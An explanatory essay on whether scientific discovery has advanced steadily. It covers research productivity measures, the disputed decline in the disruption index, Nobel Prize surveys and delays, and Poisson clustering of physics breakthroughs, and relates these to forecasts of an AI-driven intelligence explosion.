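# The historical pace of scientific discovery and what it implies for the speed of AI progress

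## What does it mean to say that science advances at a steady rate?

The pace of scientific discovery is the speed at which research adds to what people know about the world. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made it a subject of quantitative study in the early 1960s. He found that science had grown exponentially, by roughly the same percentage each year, through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. With growth like this, a large share of all scientists are recent, and Price opens *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the posthumous edition of his best-known book, with the estimate that at least four in five of all the scientists in history were alive as he wrote. He did not think this growth could last, because another hundredfold increase would give the United States "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) quote the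 passage in *Growth of global science* and conclude that the ceiling is not yet in sight. UNESCO counted 8.8 million scientists worldwide in 2018, 13.7 percent more than four years earlier, according to Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021).

It is much less clear that great discoveries have multiplied too. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) treats it as a central paradox of modern science that publications have exploded while progress seems to slow. Matt Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, points to the Nobel Prizes: before the 1970s about 90 percent of awards went to work from the previous twenty years, and by 2015 the share was closer to half. However, a growing backlog of deserving older work would produce the same shift, since the committees can honour only so much in a year. Collison and Nielsen (2018) had scientists compare Nobel-winning discoveries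 from different decades and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Science is getting less bang for its buck*. Other researchers dispute the slowdown. One widely reported study found a decline in the share of papers that break with earlier work, but Tijssen and colleagues cite replications that found a much smaller decline or none.

Whether science advances at a steady rate matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence because it bears on the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes this possibility seriously, but it also cites a figure that counts against it, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Since 1930 the number of researchers has risen about twentyfold, while the rate of technological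 progress has stayed roughly constant. If exponentially more human effort has produced only steady progress, self-improving machines might run into the same limit. Chollet argued that they would in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012).

A feedback loop alone is not enough to escape that limit. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, went on sale in 1959 and saved researchers trips to the library, including the Xerox researchers designing the next copier. This created a feedback loop of sorts, but it died out almost at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how the same thing could happen with AI. If a first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but those successors improve the next generation by only a factor of 1.5, the acceleration dies away. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of effort at least doubles the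 results, many times in a row.

So a good deal hangs on the claim that past progress was steady, and the word covers several different claims.

### Stock and flow, input and output

The stock of knowledge is everything researchers have found out up to a given date, and the flow is what they add to it in a year. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, note that gross domestic product is a flow, so a country can shrink its stock of a natural resource without any fall in that year's figure. In science, the usual mistake is to treat a growing stock as evidence of a rising flow. By the count of Tijssen and colleagues, researchers have published almost 80 million papers since 1963. That total would have kept growing even if the yearly flow had halved, so its growth shows only that the flow is above zero.

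Research input is the effort that goes into discovery, measured in researchers, money or computing power. Even the number of researchers depends on who counts as one. *How many Researchers are there in the World* (Haak, Ayan and Ginther, 2021) gives two figures, 14 million full-time equivalents and 97 million people who do research and development as a main or secondary part of their job. UNESCO's figure of 8.8 million is lower than both.

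Output is even harder to measure. Papers are easy to count, but most of them are not breakthroughs, in the sense of discoveries that specialists later judge to be of first importance. Economic value is another possible measure, but it ranks ideas very differently from how a historian of genius would. Cowen and Southwood compare Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 design for a machine with flapping wings, which had essentially no effect on anyone's life, with the heavier mouldboard plough, which had far more economic value because it made the stiff soils of northern Europe much more productive and fed a great many people.

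Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research input, so it depends on how each is measured. Tijssen and colleagues followed academic research from 2000 to 2021, with data on researchers and spending from 47 countries. Publications and university research spending both roughly tripled, while the number of university researchers doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3, with most of the rise before 2015, but papers per unit of spending have been flat since about 2003. Even the rise per person depends on the measure used. Work by Fanelli and Larivière, which Tijssen and colleagues cite, found no increase in the publication rate of individual authors.

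Two people can analyze the same set of papers, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether scientists have become more productive.

### Three meanings of "steady"

Steady scientific progress can mean that the number of breakthroughs each year stays the same, however many researchers there are. It can also mean that each researcher contributes as much as before, so that twice as many researchers make twice as many breakthroughs. Or it can mean that something measurable, such as crop yields or computer power, improves by the same percentage every year. All three can be true at once only in special cases, and in a growing field they usually aren't.

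Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 8,000 over fifty years and makes two breakthroughs every year. Its yearly output is steady, but its output per researcher falls eightfold, from one breakthrough a year for every 500 researchers to one for every 4,000. If the field started with 100 breakthroughs, it has 200 after fifty years, so the two it adds each year have gone from 2 percent of the total to 1 percent.

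The number of breakthroughs the field in this example would need in its last year to count as steady depends on the measure. It would need two to keep the yearly number constant, a little over five to keep the stock growing at 2 percent a year, and sixteen to keep output per researcher constant. If it makes only two, a critic can call it stagnant by either of the last two measures, while a defender can point out that its yearly number has not fallen.

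I don't think any one of these meanings is right for all purposes. A government that pays 8,000 salaries has good reason to look at output per researcher. A patient waiting for a treatment cares how soon the next discovery arrives, not how many people it took. Cowen and Southwood find a similar split in economic data. Growth in output per head has slowed in rich countries such as the United States, Germany and Britain. But total world output rose from well under $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion, and it has recently grown by 3 to 4 percent a year, which they think is faster than in earlier centuries. They conclude that whether scientific progress is slowing depends on how much weight one gives to totals and how much to output per head.

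### The same chips, level or explosive

Percentages cause the most trouble, because a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage looks constant in one unit and explosive in another. The standard example is the transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build computer chips. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 of them, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. NVIDIA gives 336 billion for its Rubin processor of 2026. That is an increase of about 146 million times, or 27 doublings in 55 years: one every two years, the rhythm that engineers call Moore's law. (Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting only one of them removes a single doubling and barely changes the rhythm.)

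If the growth had been perfectly even, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen by about 41 percent every year, even though the first doubling added 2,300 transistors and the last added 168 billion. If A is the number of transistors on a chip, the flow is the yearly change, dA/dt, and the percentage rate is (dA/dt)/A. When A doubles every two years, so does the flow, and the percentage rate stays constant.

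The choice of unit changes estimates of how productive researchers are. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the percentage rate stayed the same, each researcher achieves about one eighteenth as much by their measure. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues redid the calculation assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. The number that chipmakers added per year was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Dividing that increase by the same 18 gives a rise in output per researcher of about 64,000-fold.

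Michael Webb, who wrote the original paper with Bloom, Jones and John Van Reenen, defended measuring progress in percentages at a conference that Scott Alexander describes in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*. A new material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller along one dimension lets engineers fit 5 percent more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. Guzey and colleagues accept that some ideas work like this, but they describe others that might add less. They also point out that the growth curve can't show which unit is right, because a constant stream of ideas that each add a percentage produces exactly the same curve as a growing stream of ideas that each add a fixed amount.

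I find Webb's answer the more natural one for chips, but it depends on how chips work and doesn't by itself carry over to other fields. When Bloom and colleagues turned to medicine, they counted years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages. They went back to percentages for crops, although Guzey and colleagues show that yields had also grown by roughly fixed amounts. The critics' sharpest objection to the medical reasoning is that if one picks whichever unit makes past progress look level, output is constant by construction, and productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, no matter what those researchers achieved.

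Bloom and colleagues concede part of this. They call their definition of an idea convenient and say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" The transistor result supports that narrower claim, because the same percentage improvement takes far more people than it used to. It doesn't show whether each of those people has fewer or smaller ideas.

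Forecasts require the same care. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses a century of technological progress in a decade, and its model measures progress as percentage growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not accounted for by labour, capital and land. The model's normal rate is 1.25 percent a year, so the accelerated rate is about 12.5 percent. After ten years at that rate, an economy could produce a little over three times as much from the same inputs, about the same gain as a century at the normal rate. That is a very large claim, but it is different from claiming that physicists would make ten times as many breakthroughs a year.

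A field might multiply its researchers and still make breakthroughs at the old rate for several reasons. The extra people may duplicate each other's work or face harder problems, and Alexander thinks steady progress is what one should expect from exponentially growing effort. Some participants at the same conference suggested that only the best researchers move a field forward, and that they would have joined it anyway, so expansion mostly adds people who are merely competent. Diversity may matter too, if people with different training and backgrounds try a wider range of approaches than similar people would. *Innovation by Displacement* argues that breakthroughs come when new ideas supplant dominant ones. If the scientists who built their careers on the old ideas will not give them up, a field may have to wait for them to retire.

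## How can the pace of discovery be measured?

To find out whether a growing field really makes breakthroughs at the old rate, researchers would have to count them. No database records breakthroughs, so they count other things and hope that these rise and fall with discovery. The simplest is the number of papers. According to Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026), scientists published 1.51 million articles in 2000 and 7.23 million in 2025, and the increase of 11.9 percent in 2025 was the largest for any year since 2002. A paper count gives the discovery of DNA's structure the same weight as a routine follow-up. It also depends heavily on the database. Reviewer3 counts 5.7 million articles for 2022, about twice the 2.82 million in the earlier study that it set out to repeat. Patent counts have the same faults, and because laws of nature can't be patented, they also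 leave out most of physics.

Citations separate the papers that other scientists use from those they ignore, but the value of a citation changes over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) note in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* that the median paper of the 1980s collected two citations in its first five years, while the median paper of the 2000s collected nine. Citations rose because there were more papers with longer reference lists, not because the typical paper had become four times as important. Citations also reflect usefulness more than discovery. *Innovation by Displacement* points out that Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring protein is still among the most cited in molecular biology, partly because nothing has replaced its method. Some fundamental ideas, however, become so familiar that scientists stop citing them.

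Another approach is to look for new words, since scientists who open up a new subject usually need new terms for it. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) divided the number of different words in paper titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010, this ratio fell by 76.5 percent in the social sciences and by 88 percent in technology, with other fields in between. For patent titles, the fall between 1980 and 2010 ranged from 32.5 to 81 percent. The most common verbs in titles also changed, from ones such as "produce", "determine" and "measure" in 1950 to ones such as "improve", "enhance" and "associate" in 2010.

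The change in verbs is suggestive, but the ratio is flawed because it tends to fall as a field publishes more, even if researchers coin new terms as fast as ever. A hundred titles about superconductors use the word "superconductor" a hundred times but add it to the vocabulary only once. A new term may also just rename an old idea.

### Experts and physical units

One could also ask specialists, as Collison and Nielsen did about Nobel-winning discoveries. Expert judgement can catch mistakes that automatic measures make. For example, one popular measure of novelty is whether a paper cites an unusual combination of journals. Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which laid the foundations of computing, would look conventional by that standard because, as *Innovation by Displacement* notes, its seven references were standard works of logic and mathematics that any young logician would have cited.

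Experts can judge a few hundred discoveries but not 25 million papers. They are also least reliable about recent discoveries, whose importance has had little time to become clear, and recent years matter most in an argument about a slowdown.

Measuring progress in physical units avoids relying on citations or opinions. A tonne of wheat per hectare is the same quantity in 1950 and in 2020, which is why Bloom and colleagues could use crop yields to track research productivity in farming. But such units exist only where research has one obvious practical aim. No physical unit can compare the discovery of DNA's structure with the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Yields also depend on fertiliser, irrigation and weather as well as new ideas, and researchers still have to choose whether to measure growth in percentages or fixed amounts.

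Economists who want a single measure of all discovery use productivity growth across the whole economy. Ritter (2026) observes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that this growth has been slower in the United States than it was in the 1950s and 1960s, even though research has expanded. However, many steps lie between a laboratory discovery and its effect on the economy, and the slowdown could come from any of them.

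### The disruption index

Much of the recent argument concerns a measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The disruption index, or CD index, is a number from -1 to 1 that depends on whether later papers cite a work instead of its sources or together with them. The idea behind it is that a paper which replaces earlier work makes that work unnecessary to cite. The formula is

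(F - B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. Most studies count only papers from the first five years after publication.

Suppose that six later papers cite only the work (F), two cite it together with its references (B), and two cite only the references (R). The score is (6 - 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. If F and B changed places, the score would be -0.4, and the work would count as consolidating, meaning that it strengthens what came before. R affects the size of the score but not its sign. If 32 papers instead of two cited only the references, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.1.

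Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced Linus Pauling's triple helix, scores 0.62 in Park and colleagues' data. Kohn and Sham's 1965 method for calculating the structure of electrons scores -0.22, because it built on existing theorems that physicists went on citing. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on RNA viruses scores -0.55. All three won Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a discovery was unimportant. Park and colleagues regard both high-scoring and low-scoring work as potential breakthroughs.

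A high score doesn't mean that a discovery was important, either. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose score is based on only three later papers, two in F and one in B. It scores 0.33, about twice the 0.16 scored by the patent on Google's method for ranking web pages.

Larrègue and Gingras also compared countries, using data that other researchers had used to link disruption with young scientists. Iraq ranked first, with a positive score for 57.5 percent of its articles, followed by Nigeria with 56 percent. China ranked 66th with 26.9 percent, although its researchers were about as early in their careers as those in Iraq and Nigeria. The ten highest-scoring countries published an average of 1,836 articles, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest-scoring. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index reflects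 the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local sources over international ones. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (Newig and thirteen co-authors, 2026) similarly concludes that high scores in the social sciences often come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that don't engage with each other's work.

The index can still be useful for comparing large groups of papers over time, provided that its errors stay about the same from one decade to the next. Most of the dispute is about whether the errors are that stable.

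### The decline and the missing references

Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010, taken from the Web of Science database, and for 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They found a steep fall in every broad field. The average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences, a drop of 91.9 percent, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. For patents, they report that the average fell between 1980 and 2010 by 78.7 percent in computers and communications and by 91.5 percent in drugs and medicine. A figure caption gives 93.5 and 96.4 percent instead, but the averages in the text fit the lower numbers. The steepest falls came early. The index also fell in four other collections of papers, in leading journals, and among papers that had won Nobel Prizes.

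The most damaging objection is that a work with no references in the database scores exactly 1 as soon as a single later paper cites it. No later paper can be counted as citing the work's references, so B and R are both zero and the formula reduces to F/F. A conference report with one citation and no recorded references therefore counts as more disruptive than the paper on the structure of DNA.

This distorts the trend because such records are more common in some periods than in others. Suppose that in some field ordinary papers always average 0.02. If 30 percent of the early records lack references, the early average is about 0.31. If only 2 percent of later records lack them, the later average is about 0.04. The average falls by almost nine tenths solely because the records have improved.

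Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that flaws in the data drove the measured decline. They noticed that a bug in plotting software had removed 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all with a score of 1, from Park and colleagues' charts of the spread of scores, although the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did have references. When they excluded the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

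Patents had a further problem because the digital records begin in 1976, so a patent from 1980 that cited only older inventions could seem to cite nothing. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) corrected for such gaps in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, the correction lowered the average disruption score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, and the corrected average fell only to 0.04 by 2005.

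### The reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains after accounting for works without references. They excluded every paper without references from SciSciNet, the database Holst and colleagues had used, and found that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That is slightly more than the rise in women's share of research teams over the same period (13.56 points). They also applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, to their original data. The index fell by 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010. They say the decline for papers is about as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

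Park and colleagues also criticized the data Holst and colleagues used. They found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet sample they could check wasn't research. It included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which wouldn't be expected to cite earlier literature. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The original study had excluded the other three. Park and colleagues add that some important papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on the invention of holography, really have no references, and that a study of disruption shouldn't exclude them.

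The reply shows that some of the decline remains, but that it is smaller than the 2023 paper reported. Average scores for papers originally fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so a fall of 0.082 is roughly a fifth as large. For patents, about half of the decline remains. The comparison is rough because the statistical model also adjusts for other things, including the number of references. The change of 15.53 percentile points is smaller than it sounds, because most scores are so close to zero that a tiny change moves a paper past many others.

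*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to the critics' university in Brussels (VUB, 2026). INSEAD, Park's business school, says the reply appeared the same day. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the Web of Science licence kept Park and colleagues from publishing their paper-level data. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) treat the dispute as an argument for more open methods. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved, though he saw signs of a compromise.

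### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, growing reference lists would bias the disruption index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, found that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. In *Nature* the average rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020. A longer list is more likely to include a heavily cited paper, which adds many papers to R.

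Petersen and colleagues make the effect visible by rewriting the index as

[(F - B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The top part always lies between -1 and 1, but the bottom part can grow without limit. In the example with F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, the index is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Suppose the paper had also cited a celebrated paper, which 190 other papers cite in the next five years without citing anything else in the example. R would rise to 192 and the index would fall to 0.5 / 25 = 0.02, even though the discovery is the same.

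In their 2024 paper, Petersen and colleagues tested this with a simulated literature that grew for 150 periods. When both the number of papers and the length of their reference lists grew at realistic rates, the average index fell about as much as in the real data. When they froze the lists at 34 references from period 108 onwards, the index stopped falling and began to rise. They also found a natural comparison in the journal *PNAS*, which from 2011 published some longer articles online only. These articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but the two groups were otherwise very similar. The longer articles had scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

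Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for reference lists, citations and team size. The remaining trend was "at the level of noise". This is good evidence against a recent decline, but the data don't cover the earlier decades, when Park and colleagues found the steepest fall. Those decades also have the most missing references.

Park and colleagues had foreseen the problem of longer reference lists. One of their corrections subtracted the number of references in a paper from R, but Petersen and colleagues object that R can be so much larger that the subtraction hardly matters. In their later reply, Park and colleagues removed R from the index, which still declined. This is a better answer, but changes in citation habits could still have caused the decline. B increases when authors cite a paper along with its sources, which online links make easy,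 and when they cite themselves, which they do more often than they used to.

### How much do a hundred studies add?

Many studies support the claim that science has become less disruptive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies and report that the "large majority" found a decline. In their summary, they identify eight exceptions that found rising, stable or mixed results. For example, AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and fetal surgery did so over several decades. They argue that if the decline came only from an error in the formula used to measure disruption, every field's score would have fallen alike. This is a fair argument against the whole decline being an artefact, but an error can exist alongside real differences between fields.

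The 105 studies are much less independent than one would expect from their number. Three of the five people who compiled the list wrote the 2023 paper. The five began with works that cite four articles on disruption, two of them by members of the team, and added others by hand. Twenty of the studies use one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and seven more use SciSciNet, which derives from it. If old records in Microsoft Academic Graph lack references, all 27 studies may have the same flaw.

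The list also counts some studies generously. It includes both the 2023 paper and the reply to its critics as evidence. It also includes the critique by Holst and colleagues, because its statistical tables still contain a significant decline. Other entries didn't measure a trend in disruption directly. One found that questionable journals publish papers that are less disruptive and have gained market share, and Wu and colleagues infer a decline from this.

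Studies that don't use citations are stronger evidence here. One of them analyzed the vocabulary of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Another compared a citation measure with a text measure for patents and found that the citation measure fell steadily, while the text measure went up and down with the economy. Several of the others deal with cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. These may be informative about creative work in general, but they are weak evidence about physics or biology.

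So the average probably fell, but by less than the first reports suggested. The size of the decline depends on corrections that specialists still dispute.

### What a falling average means

Even the original decline would not have meant that science was producing fewer disruptive works. Imagine that a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 1,000 are highly disruptive and score 0.8, while the rest score zero. The average is 0.08. If the field grows to 100,000 papers a year and still has 1,000 that score 0.8, the average falls by 90 percent, to 0.008.

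Park and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own data. The total number of papers and patents grew enormously, and a randomly chosen paper became much less likely to be disruptive, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents (those scoring above 0.25) stayed nearly constant from year to year.

The constant number of highly disruptive works calls for as much caution as the decline, because works without recorded references score 1 and so count as highly disruptive. Better records could change this trend too. After the correction by Macher and colleagues, the number of strongly disruptive patents rose over the long term. A highly disruptive work also isn't necessarily a breakthrough, and a breakthrough may not score as highly disruptive. Baltimore's Nobel-winning paper scored -0.55, so it isn't counted, while any cited editorial that entered the database without references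 would be.

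## Have breakthroughs in physics come steadily or in bursts?

Physics has few enough undisputed breakthroughs to list by name instead of averaging over millions of papers. The list usually starts in 1687, when Isaac Newton published laws of motion and gravitation that covered both falling stones and orbiting planets. Mathematicians spent much of the next century extending this mechanics, and the next theories of similar reach came from the study of heat and electricity. Between the 1840s and the 1860s, physicists worked out thermodynamics, including the laws that energy changes form but never disappears and that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot by itself. Michael Faraday found in 1831 that a changing magnetic field drives an electric current, and in 1865 James Clerk Maxwell described electricity, magnetism and light with one set of equations.

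Physics then changed so much in a few decades that a physicist trained in 1890 would have had to relearn the foundations of the subject by 1930. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot bodies give off energy in small packets, or quanta. Albert Einstein published special relativity, a new account of space and time, in 1905. Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911, and Einstein published general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others built quantum mechanics, the theory of matter on the scale of atoms, in 1925 and 1926. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes.

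The next big theory, the Standard Model, took about four decades to build. It describes all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Physicists completed the part covering light and electrons in the late 1940s, proposed quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons) in 1964, and finished the theory by the mid-1970s. Since then particle physicists have mostly found what it predicted, including the W and Z particles in 1983, the top quark in 1995 and the Higgs boson in 2012. The surprises came from other parts of physics. In 1986 two researchers in Zurich found ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Astronomers detected a planet around a Sun-like star in 1995 and discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In 2015 the LIGO detectors picked up gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein had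 predicted a century earlier.

Physics appears to have had one great burst of breakthroughs between 1895 and 1930, with slower progress before and after. The slower progress before 1895 is easy to explain, because hardly anyone was doing physics. Historians generally estimate that the world had between 1,000 and 1,500 physicists around 1900. No census exists for today, but common estimates are several hundred thousand. The American Physical Society has grown from 36 founders in 1899 to about 50,000 members, though some are students or foreigners, so the comparison overstates the growth. The rise had at least one serious interruption. American universities awarded roughly 1,500 physics doctorates a year around 1970 and about a third fewer a decade later.

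Even by a cautious estimate, there are now a hundred times as many physicists as when the burst began, but no one claims that they make a hundred times as many discoveries on the scale of relativity. A list of famous dates is too crude for any finer comparison, because it doesn't show how important each discovery was.

### Asking physicists to choose

Collison and Nielsen tried to fill that gap with a survey. They asked 93 physicists from leading university departments to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (the faint afterglow of the Big Bang), and pick the more important contribution to scientific understanding. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs, about fifteen each.

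Clancy explains that each decade's score, calculated from these pairs, estimates how likely a randomly chosen discovery from that decade is to beat a randomly chosen discovery from another. If discoveries from the 1920s were paired with discoveries from other decades 200 times and won 140 times, the 1920s would score 70 percent. An ordinary decade would score about 50 percent. Each discovery counts toward the decade in which researchers made it, regardless of when it won the prize.

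Physics discoveries from the first decade of the century scored poorly, partly because one prize was for automatic regulators that controlled the lamps of lighthouses and buoys. Those from the 1910s, 1920s and 1930s scored highest, and scores have gradually declined since. In chemistry and medicine, by contrast, discoveries from the second half of the century scored higher than those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

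A decade's score is an average, so, like the average disruption index, it can fall just because there is more ordinary work alongside the great discoveries. Clancy fairly answers part of this objection by pointing out that the committee picks winners from a pool of candidates that has grown enormously. If the supply of great discoveries had grown with the pool, the winners should have become more impressive, because the best of 10,000 candidates should beat the best of 100. Instead, the winners in physics became less impressive.

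A harder problem is that physicists rank discoveries by what later work has built on them. Quantum mechanics underlies nearly all the work that the 93 respondents do. A discovery from 1985 has had sixty fewer years to become indispensable, and careful pairing can't correct for that. The scores for chemistry and medicine suggest that this bias isn't overwhelming, since it should have favoured the early decades there too, but it could still account for some of the decline in physics.

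The series ends with the 1980s because Collison and Nielsen counted only three prizewinning physics discoveries made since 1990, too few for a reliable score. They took the shortage as bad news, but their count looks too low. By 2018, the Nobel Foundation's list, *All Nobel Prizes in Physics*, already included at least five: the Bose–Einstein condensate (a state of ultracold matter, first made from atoms in 1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe, neutrino mass, graphene (a single-layer sheet of carbon, 2004) and gravitational waves. Some of these discoveries arguably began before 1990, but it's hard to get the count down to three.

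The list has also grown. The discovery of the 1995 planet won a share of the 2019 prize. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) reports that Halzen won for IceCube, an observatory in the Antarctic ice that made the first detections of high-energy neutrinos from space in 2013. A new survey could probably give the 1990s a score. It would also include two more prizes for the 1980s. The 2024 prize recognized work that led to modern machine learning, much of it done in that decade, and the 2025 prize recognized experiments from the mid-1980s that showed quantum effects in an electrical circuit large enough to hold (VOV World, 2025).

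### The lengthening wait for a prize

A forty-year wait like that would have been very unusual a century ago. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between each winning discovery and its award. Before 1940, 61 percent of physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery and 11 percent came after more than twenty. After 1985, the figures were 15 percent and 60 percent. The paper fitted an exponential curve to the delays in each field. In physics the fitted delay grew by 1.2 percent a year, a rate that would double it about every 58 years. In both chemistry and medicine it grew by 0.8 percent a year.

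A single average hides most of the change over time in the delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) gives a mean delay of 18.2 years for 217 papers behind the physics prizes, but those papers appeared in 1954 on average. In *From Discovery To Recognition*, Pendlebury put the average wait in physics and chemistry since 1945 at about 12 years and remarked on the 26-year wait for the 1988 physics prize, which would now be normal.

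The delay also depends on which event counts as the discovery. Peter Higgs and François Englert shared the 2013 prize for a theory they had published 49 years earlier, in 1964. In 2012, one year before the prize, experimenters found the particle the theory predicted.

Becattini and colleagues take the trend to mean that groundbreaking discoveries are becoming rarer. They argue that having more scientists, longer lives and longer training affects every field, so these changes can't explain why the delay grew faster in physics than in medicine. They reject the rival explanation that the backlog of deserving work is growing.

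The backlog explanation deserves more credit, because the delay between discovery and prize can grow even when discoveries come at a steady rate. If physicists make three prizeworthy discoveries every year and the committee honours two, oldest first, then after sixty years it will have honoured 120 of the 180 and reached the discoveries of year forty. The delay will be twenty years and still growing. Knight Science Journalism reported that the astronomer Martin Rees also blamed a backlog.

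Becattini and colleagues have two replies. First, the committee sometimes acts fast, as when it rewarded the discovery of graphene after six years, so it evidently doesn't work through a queue in order. Second, if breakthroughs were as common as ever, some recent ones should be as important as relativity, and the committee would be unlikely to reward lesser work before them. The prize's history casts doubt on the second reply, because the committee never gave a prize for relativity in Einstein's lifetime. His award, for 1921, singled out the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

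Later figures also weaken the contrast between fields. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports that in the decade to 2023, the average delay was longest in chemistry, at 30 years, and shortest in medicine, at 26. Physics fell between them, so it no longer looks like a special case. The delay has grown, but that alone can't show whether there are too few new discoveries or too many old ones still awaiting prizes.

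### What would chance alone produce?

Before explaining a burst of discoveries, it's worth asking how bursty a perfectly steady science would look. The standard model for this is the Poisson process, in which events happen at random and independently of each other, at a constant average rate. If r is the average number of events per year, the chance of none in t years is

e^(-rt)

and the chance of exactly n is

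(rt)^n × e^(-rt) / n!

If a science makes one great breakthrough every five years on average (r = 0.2), and breakthroughs arrive at random, the gaps between them will rarely be close to five years. About 18 percent will be shorter than one year and 14 percent longer than ten. A decade will have two breakthroughs on average, but there is a 77 percent chance that at least one decade in a century has none, and a 42 percent chance that at least one has five or more. A historian of that century would very likely find a period of stagnation and quite possibly a golden age, and might look for the causes of each. Wikipedia's *Poisson clumping* describes how random events can seem to come in bursts even when their underlying rate is uniform.

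To test whether real clusters exceed this, one divides history into equal periods and counts the events in each. In a Poisson process the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean. If x is the count in a period and m is the mean count, the test statistic is

D = Σ(x - m)² / m

Chance alone makes D roughly equal to the number of periods minus one. A much larger value means that the events bunch together.

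*Nobel Prizes for Physics, 1901–2021*, by Chase, Gibbs and Wevers, gives approximate dates for the work behind most prizes up to 2004, which is enough for a rough test. It has one clear error that matters here, dating the discovery of pulsars to 1974 instead of 1967. With that corrected, the number of dated contributions in each decade from the 1900s to the 1970s is 6, 9, 13, 17, 11, 16, 14 and 10. The mean is 12 and the squared differences from it add up to 96, so D = 96 / 12 = 8. If discoveries came at random at a constant average rate, D would be about 7, and would exceed 14 only one time in twenty. Counted by decade, these discoveries look as steady as such a random process would be.

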